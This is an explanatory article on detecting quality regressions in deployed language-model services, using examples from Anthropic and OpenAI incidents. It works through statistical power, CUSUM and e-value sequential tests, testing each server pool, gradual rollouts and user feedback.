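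The content of a user's report can be more useful than the number of reports. A report that a response switched to Korean gives engineers a specific error to look for. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had served it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. At Anthropic, privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the reported ones especially valuable.

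Records from many sessions can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code sooner, and that it reasoned less. Many of these symptoms match Anthropic's explanation, though that explanation doesn't confirm every claim in her analysis. This kind of audit has no controlled baseline, because the user's tasks may change along with the software.

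Users can sometimes find a fault without judging the quality of answers. In August 2026, some ChatGPT customers inspected the technical data sent with their responses. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported requesting GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning on August 23, but the data listed the smaller GPT-5.5-mini as the model that answered. The user saw no notice of a switch and found on August 26 that routing had returned to normal. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a customer reported the same mismatch and wrote that OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged it.

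A single mismatch of this kind shows that a different model answered, which a pass-rate test might need thousands of tasks to suggest. It doesn't show why the model was switched. Some people in the first thread had also received security warnings about their accounts, so their switch to the smaller model may have been a deliberate restriction. The threads also don't show the perturbation rate, because customers whose requests went to the right model had little reason to post.

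## When and where should a regression evaluation be run?

A regression evaluation is worth running if its result could change what the company does next. At the assumed severity of 30 points, a 1,000-task evaluation in early August 2025 could hardly have distinguished a service with Anthropic's routing fault from a healthy one. The company could have learned much more from a few dozen tasks sent directly to the affected servers.

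### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20% of a company's software releases contain a certain fault, and the company tests each release with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 releases, 200 have the fault and 800 are healthy, and 760 of the healthy ones pass. If the test has a power of 10%, 180 faulty releases also pass, so a release that passes still has a 19% chance (180 / 940) of having the fault, hardly lower than before the test. With a power of 80%, only 40 faulty releases pass, and the chance falls to 5% (40 / 800).

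| Power | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (1,000 tasks per run, ρ = 0.8%) | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 71% (1,000 tasks per run, ρ = 16%) | 7% | 78% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

Alarms from a weak test are unreliable too, because most of them come from healthy releases.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, adds "inconclusive" to the verdicts of pass and fail, for runs with too few trials to decide between them. By that standard, a 1,000-task run that raises no alarm is inconclusive about the 0.8% fault.

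### Run, enlarge, replace or skip

A company can decide what to do with an evaluation before spending anything on it:

1. Choose the smallest fault worth catching. If a service handles a million requests a day and the company will accept at most 5,000 extra failures, it needs to catch a drop of 0.5 points. At a severity of 30 points, that is a perturbation rate of 1.7%.
2. Find the evaluation's detection threshold at that severity, from the formula or by mixing healthy and degraded responses as described earlier.
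3. If the threshold is at or below the chosen rate, run the evaluation.
4. If it is slightly above, enlarge the evaluation or compare the same items on both versions. Halving the threshold takes four times as many tasks.
5. If it is far above, replace the evaluation with a test that raises the rate or looks for a distinctive error.
6. If no affordable test reaches the chosen rate, skip the evaluation for this purpose and limit the harm in other ways, such as a gradual rollout.

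With 1,000 tasks per run, the threshold in the running example is about 18%. To catch the 16% fault, the company can run 1,300 tasks per run, or use about 540 paired items if 20% of them flip in total. Catching a fault with a rate of 1.7% would take about 119,000 tasks per run, so a different test makes more sense.

Cost can also rule out an evaluation that has enough power. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check of a complex agent costs $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios, 100 trials per scenario and $5 to $15 per trial. The 100 trials are supposed to detect a 10-point drop with 90% power. At a pass rate of 60%, detecting that drop would take about 410 trials of each version, so the real cost could be several times higher.

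An evaluation pays for itself if

**prior × power × loss avoided > cost of the test + (1 − prior) × α × cost of a false alarm,**

where the prior is the chance of a fault before the test. Suppose the prior is 20%, catching the fault saves $100,000, the test costs $2,000 and investigating a false alarm costs $10,000. The right-hand side is then $2,400. With 1,000 tasks per run, the left-hand side is $14,200 for the 16% fault and $1,200 for the 0.8% fault, so the test is worth running only for the more common fault.

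### After each change, on a schedule or continuously

A good time to run a regression evaluation is right after a change, when a fault is more likely, the previous version is a natural baseline, and the change is the likely cause of any alarm. But the company has to recognise that something has changed, and the load-balancing update that made Anthropic's routing fault much worse seemed routine. Testing after each change can also miss small losses that add up. Ten changes that each lower the score by 0.24 points lower it by 2.4 points in total, but a 5,000-task test would probably miss every one. An occasional comparison with a much older version would catch the total.

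Scheduled tests don't depend on anyone noticing a change, but they produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, thirty daily tests have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.17% per test keeps the chance over the month at about 5%, but finding the 16% fault then takes about 3,000 tasks per run instead of 1,300.

A daily test also needs a stricter rule for raising an alarm because a new fault is unlikely on any given day. If the chance of a new fault is 1%, only 14% of alarms from a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate reflect a real fault.

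LiveNerf, an independent project, has tested Claude Opus 5.5 every day since September 24, 2026. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports that the project chose its 78 questions by screening 2,336 questions four times each. The model always passed or always failed about 97% of them. In two later ten-day windows, accuracy was 0.7 points higher and 1.5 points lower than in the first ten days. The standard error was 1.8 points for each change, so neither was significant. The smallest change the project could reliably detect was about 6.6 points, which corresponds to a perturbation rate of 22% at a severity of 30 points.

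Choosing questions that the model sometimes fails also brought in flawed questions, because inconsistent grading makes the model appear to fail a question only some of the time. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

Some testers check the results repeatedly as data come in and stop at the first significant drop. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this with tests meant to be used only once, which caused too many false alarms. Sequential tests account for repeated checks by design.

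### How CUSUM detects a drop

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") is a sequential method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises after failures and falls after passes. To look for a drop from 60% to 55.2%, the tester follows these steps:

1. Start the total at 0.
2. After each pass, add ln(0.552 / 0.6), which is −0.083. After each failure, add ln(0.448 / 0.4), which is +0.113.
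3. If the total falls below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 6.1.

Each number is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is with the fault than without it. The total falls by an average of 0.0047 per task while the model is healthy, so the resets keep it close to zero, and it rises by the same average amount once the fault appears. With a threshold of 6.1, the test raises a false alarm about once in 100,000 tasks when the model is healthy, and it detects the 16% fault after about 1,100 tasks on average.

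These figures come from an approximation by David Siegmund, which *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses to design a CUSUM for models in radio networks. The average number of tasks before an alarm is

**(e^(−2θh) + 2θh − 1) / (2θ²).**

Here θ is the average amount the total changes with each task, and h is the threshold plus a small correction. Both are measured in standard deviations of a single step. θ is negative for a healthy model and positive for a faulty one.

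The delay grows roughly with 1/δ² because a smaller drop slows the total's climb in two ways. Each pass or failure is weaker evidence, so the steps are smaller, and there are fewer extra failures. The step size and the number of extra failures are both proportional to δ, so the total climbs by an average of about δ² / (2p(1 − p)) per task, where p is the healthy pass rate.

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer while adding relatively little delay to detection. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In the running example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 480 tasks to the delay.

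The next table compares CUSUM with a daily test that uses only that day's results. Both use 1,000 tasks a day and the exact healthy pass rate, and both give one false alarm per 100 days on average. In each row, CUSUM is tuned to that row's drop.

| Perturbation rate | Average delay, separate daily tests | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 5% | 11.5 days | 6.3 days |
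| 0.8% | 67 days | 44 days |

CUSUM helps most when a single day's results aren't enough. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof that a slightly modified version of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate. But even with that version, the 0.8% fault is still hard to detect. An alarm after 44 days is weak evidence of a fault if a healthy model triggers one every 100 days. Making false alarms as rare, relative to the delay, as they are for the 16% fault would lengthen the delay to about 430,000 tasks, or 14 months.

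The method is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the company estimates the healthy pass rate at 60% but it is really 57.6%, the total no longer tends to fall, and false alarms occur roughly once every 4,000 tasks instead of once every 100,000. An error that large is quite possible with a 1,000-task baseline.

Running the old and new versions side by side and feeding in the differences avoids this problem. Detecting the 16% fault this way takes about 1,900 pairs if the runs are independent, and about 930 if only 20% of tasks change result between versions.

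Another option is to keep updating the baseline from recent results. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for systems whose healthy behaviour drifts, and a fixed baseline for stable ones. An updating baseline can hide a fault that grows slowly, because the degraded results become part of the baseline.

CUSUM detects a change much faster when each observation provides more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to 33 signals that a language model produces with each token, to detect when the model starts making things up. By its estimate, each token provides about 3.5 units of evidence on average, more than 700 times as much as a task in the running example. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when an AI agent should stop relying on a stored memory.

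### Tests that work like a bet

CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one even if the model hasn't degraded. A test based on e-values instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain their test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the new version's scores differ from the old version's. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising the alarm at $20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

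They tried this on models whose safety training they had partly undone, and used a program to score the models' responses for toxicity. With up to 2,000 responses per test, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. A tolerance setting lets the tester ignore differences too small to matter. However, the test is a poor choice for faults that appear only in rare situations, because it isn't designed to find them.

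Sequential tests can also save money by stopping early. Bhardwaj reports that one reduced the number of trials by 78% in experiments with three kinds of agent task, but elsewhere in the same paper gives a saving of about 50%. Bhardwaj also proposes reusing recorded agent runs, which costs nothing extra but can't reveal a serving fault that began after the recording.

Grading is another expense. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many automatic grades with a few trusted ones, which correct the automatic grader's bias. Its test monitors the average error rate since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to faults that appear late. If the 16% fault appeared after 100 healthy days, the average pass rate would have fallen by only 0.44 points ten days later. CUSUM avoids this because its resets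 discard most of the healthy period.

### Testing each server pool

A pool is a group of servers with the same hardware and settings. If a fault affects one pool that receives 0.8% of requests, ordinary test requests have a perturbation rate of 0.8%. Sending the tests directly to that pool raises the rate to 100%. At a severity of 30 points, this reduces the number of tasks needed per run from 515,000 to about 33. An exact test, which suits such small runs better, needs around 40.

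The company doesn't know in advance which pool is faulty, so it has to test them all and use a stricter alarm rule for each. In the table, the total false-alarm rate stays at 5% and the severity stays at 30 points. The company can use one baseline run, with the number of tasks in the second column, for all the pools.

| Pools | Tasks per pool | Tasks for all pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | 62 | 620 |
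| 100 | 91 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 119,000 |

Testing each pool directly takes fewer tasks than testing through the normal routing, even with 1,000 pools. But mild faults are still hard to detect. If a pool's answers are only 3 points worse, detecting the drop takes about 3,300 tasks per run for that pool alone.

The test requests also have to resemble the affected ones. In the 2025 incident, the router sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs, so a tester would have had to send those servers ordinary short requests. Long documents might not have revealed the problem, because the servers were set up to handle them. Direct tests also bypass the router, so they can't measure how many requests it misroutes. The company could measure that more easily by counting short requests in the logs of the long-context servers.

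Some faults appear only when a server is busy. Anthropic's compiler bug depended on the batch size and on which operations ran before it. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes another fault, found by stress testing. When several requests arrived at the same time, the software could lose part of a conversation's history but still report success and pass every standard health check. A company should therefore send test tasks to each pool while it is serving users. Lindon and colleagues consider it difficult and perhaps impossible to reproduce live conditions fully in a separate test environment.

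Outside testers usually can't choose a pool, so they have to test at whatever rate the routing produces. Fang and colleagues simulated resellers and found that reliable detection required at least 15% of requests to go to another model.

### Gradual rollouts

In a gradual rollout, the company first gives a new version to a small share of users, often called a canary group, and compares them with users who still have the old version. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) recommends assigning users at random and monitoring the results continuously, so the company can stop as soon as it finds a problem.

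A smaller group limits the harm but provides less data. The table shows one day on a service that receives a million requests that day, assuming the company can grade every response as pass or fail.

| Share of users with the new version | Detection threshold (s = 30 points) | Extra failures, ρ = 0.8% | Extra failures, ρ = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 2 | 48 |
| 1% | 4.1% | 24 | 480 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 240 | 4,800 |
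| 50% | 0.8% | 1,200 | 24,000 |

If the company releases the new version to everyone after one day at 1% with no problem detected, it has had little chance of finding the 0.8% fault. It should keep comparing versions as the group grows, or keep the first group for longer, since running it for four days instead of one halves the detection threshold.

Finding the 16% fault takes about 640 responses from the new version, including about 31 extra failures, whether the version goes to a small group or to everyone. A 1% group produces those responses in an hour and a half, and a full release in about a minute. The small group helps by limiting the failures that occur after detection, while the company withdraws the new version. If withdrawal takes two hours, the fault causes another 4,000 failures in a full release but only 40 in a 1% group.

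Lindon and colleagues used sequential tests on Netflix's canary groups. One test took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, and another took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The company's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Netflix's software automatically records whether each video starts, but most language model responses come with no automatic record of whether they succeeded. If a company can grade only one in ten responses, the thresholds in the table roughly triple. The company can also send its own test tasks to the servers running the new version, so the size of the user group no longer limits the sample.

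A rollout can also end too early when a tester mistakes a lack of alarms for proof of safety. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule for stopping once the data show that any difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Ruling out a difference takes more evidence than detecting one. By their formula for a single check, ruling out a difference of 4.8 points takes about 15,000 observations of each version, compared with 1,300 for detecting it. The gap is partly because their method covers every kind of difference in a measurement, not only in its average.

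### Using cheap tests to trigger expensive ones

A company can run a test that takes little compute every day to check for any change in the model, and run the quality evaluation only after that test raises an alarm. Suppose both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate, and each quality evaluation runs 1,300 tasks on each of two versions. Running the quality evaluation daily takes about 950,000 attempts a year and gives about 18 false alarms. If the change test runs first, an unchanged model needs the quality evaluation only about 18 times a year, or 47,000 attempts, and has about one false alarm a year if errors in the two tests are independent.

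The saving reduces statistical power. If the cheap test catches 90% of harmful changes and the quality evaluation catches 80%, together they catch 72% on the first attempt. The combination also misses any fault that the cheap test can't detect. A one-token logprob test with ten requests will usually miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, unless the company runs it on each pool.

Response length is another signal that is easy to measure. LiveNerf lowered Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from high to medium to check its own sensitivity. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, which could easily be chance, but output tokens fell by 26%. When it substituted the older Opus 5, accuracy again showed no clear difference, while output tokens fell by about 23%.

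*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) trains a small program to predict a grader's scores from token probabilities, which indicate how uncertain the model was as it wrote. For some models, the predicted average scores for different kinds of conversation closely matched the grader's, with correlations of up to 0.91, but for others the method worked poorly. A company would have to check it on its own model first.

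An alarm needs a planned response. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests responses such as an audit, human review, switching to a fallback and suspending the affected feature. Switching back to the old version is often easy, so a company can do that after a fairly weak alarm and then collect more evidence.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said they would change

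After the 2025 incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its live systems. Live testing keeps evaluations from bypassing the faulty routing, but it doesn't raise the perturbation rate. With 1,000 tasks a day through the normal routing, CUSUM would still take more than a year to detect the 0.8% fault reliably. The 16% rate lasted only one hour, in which such a monitor would complete about 42 tasks. Testing each pool separately would help far more, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does this or how many tasks it runs.

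The company's new test for unexpected characters is easier to justify because it needs few enough responses to run at every deployment.

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Larger evaluations are a suitable remedy because a prompt change affects every request. But if 20% of items flip and the total false-alarm rate is held to 5%, testing 20 lines for a 3-point drop takes about 3,000 paired items per line, or 60,000 in all. The company could first test the whole prompt, which takes about 1,400 items, and test single lines only if the score falls. Testing the whole prompt also matters because the harmful line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes.

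Anthropic also promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce intelligence, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for a while before wider release. This gives users time to do things that tests leave out, such as resuming an old session. But the bug that deleted old reasoning came from a change meant only to improve efficiency, so the company might not have applied the new rule to that change.

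That bug might have been easier to detect without measuring quality, because it also made the service reprocess text that it would normally have cached. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Comparing reprocessing rates between the old and new versions could have revealed the bug, as could better code review. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and its surrounding context, the model found the bug.

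The company also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. This should expose them to more of the faults customers encounter, but it would have helped little with the fault that deleted reasoning, because employees had trouble reproducing it even in the public version.

OpenAI's response to the Codex complaints fits the calculations better in one respect. According to Tibo, the company ran evaluations on its different combinations of server cluster and hardware. If a fault is confined to one combination, evaluating that combination raises the perturbation rate to 100%. The company also planned to remove 80 more feature flags, which would leave fewer versions of the product to test.

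OpenAI also wanted enough user feedback to spot a problem in any one cluster. That feedback is now linked to the hardware behind each response, which makes complaint counts much more useful. Suppose again that a million requests a day produce 400 complaints, and that one faulty pool serves 0.8% of requests with a severity of 30 points. Over ten days, the fault adds 24 complaints to a normal total of 4,000, too few to notice. In that pool alone, complaints rise from about 32 to 56, more than four standard deviations above normal.
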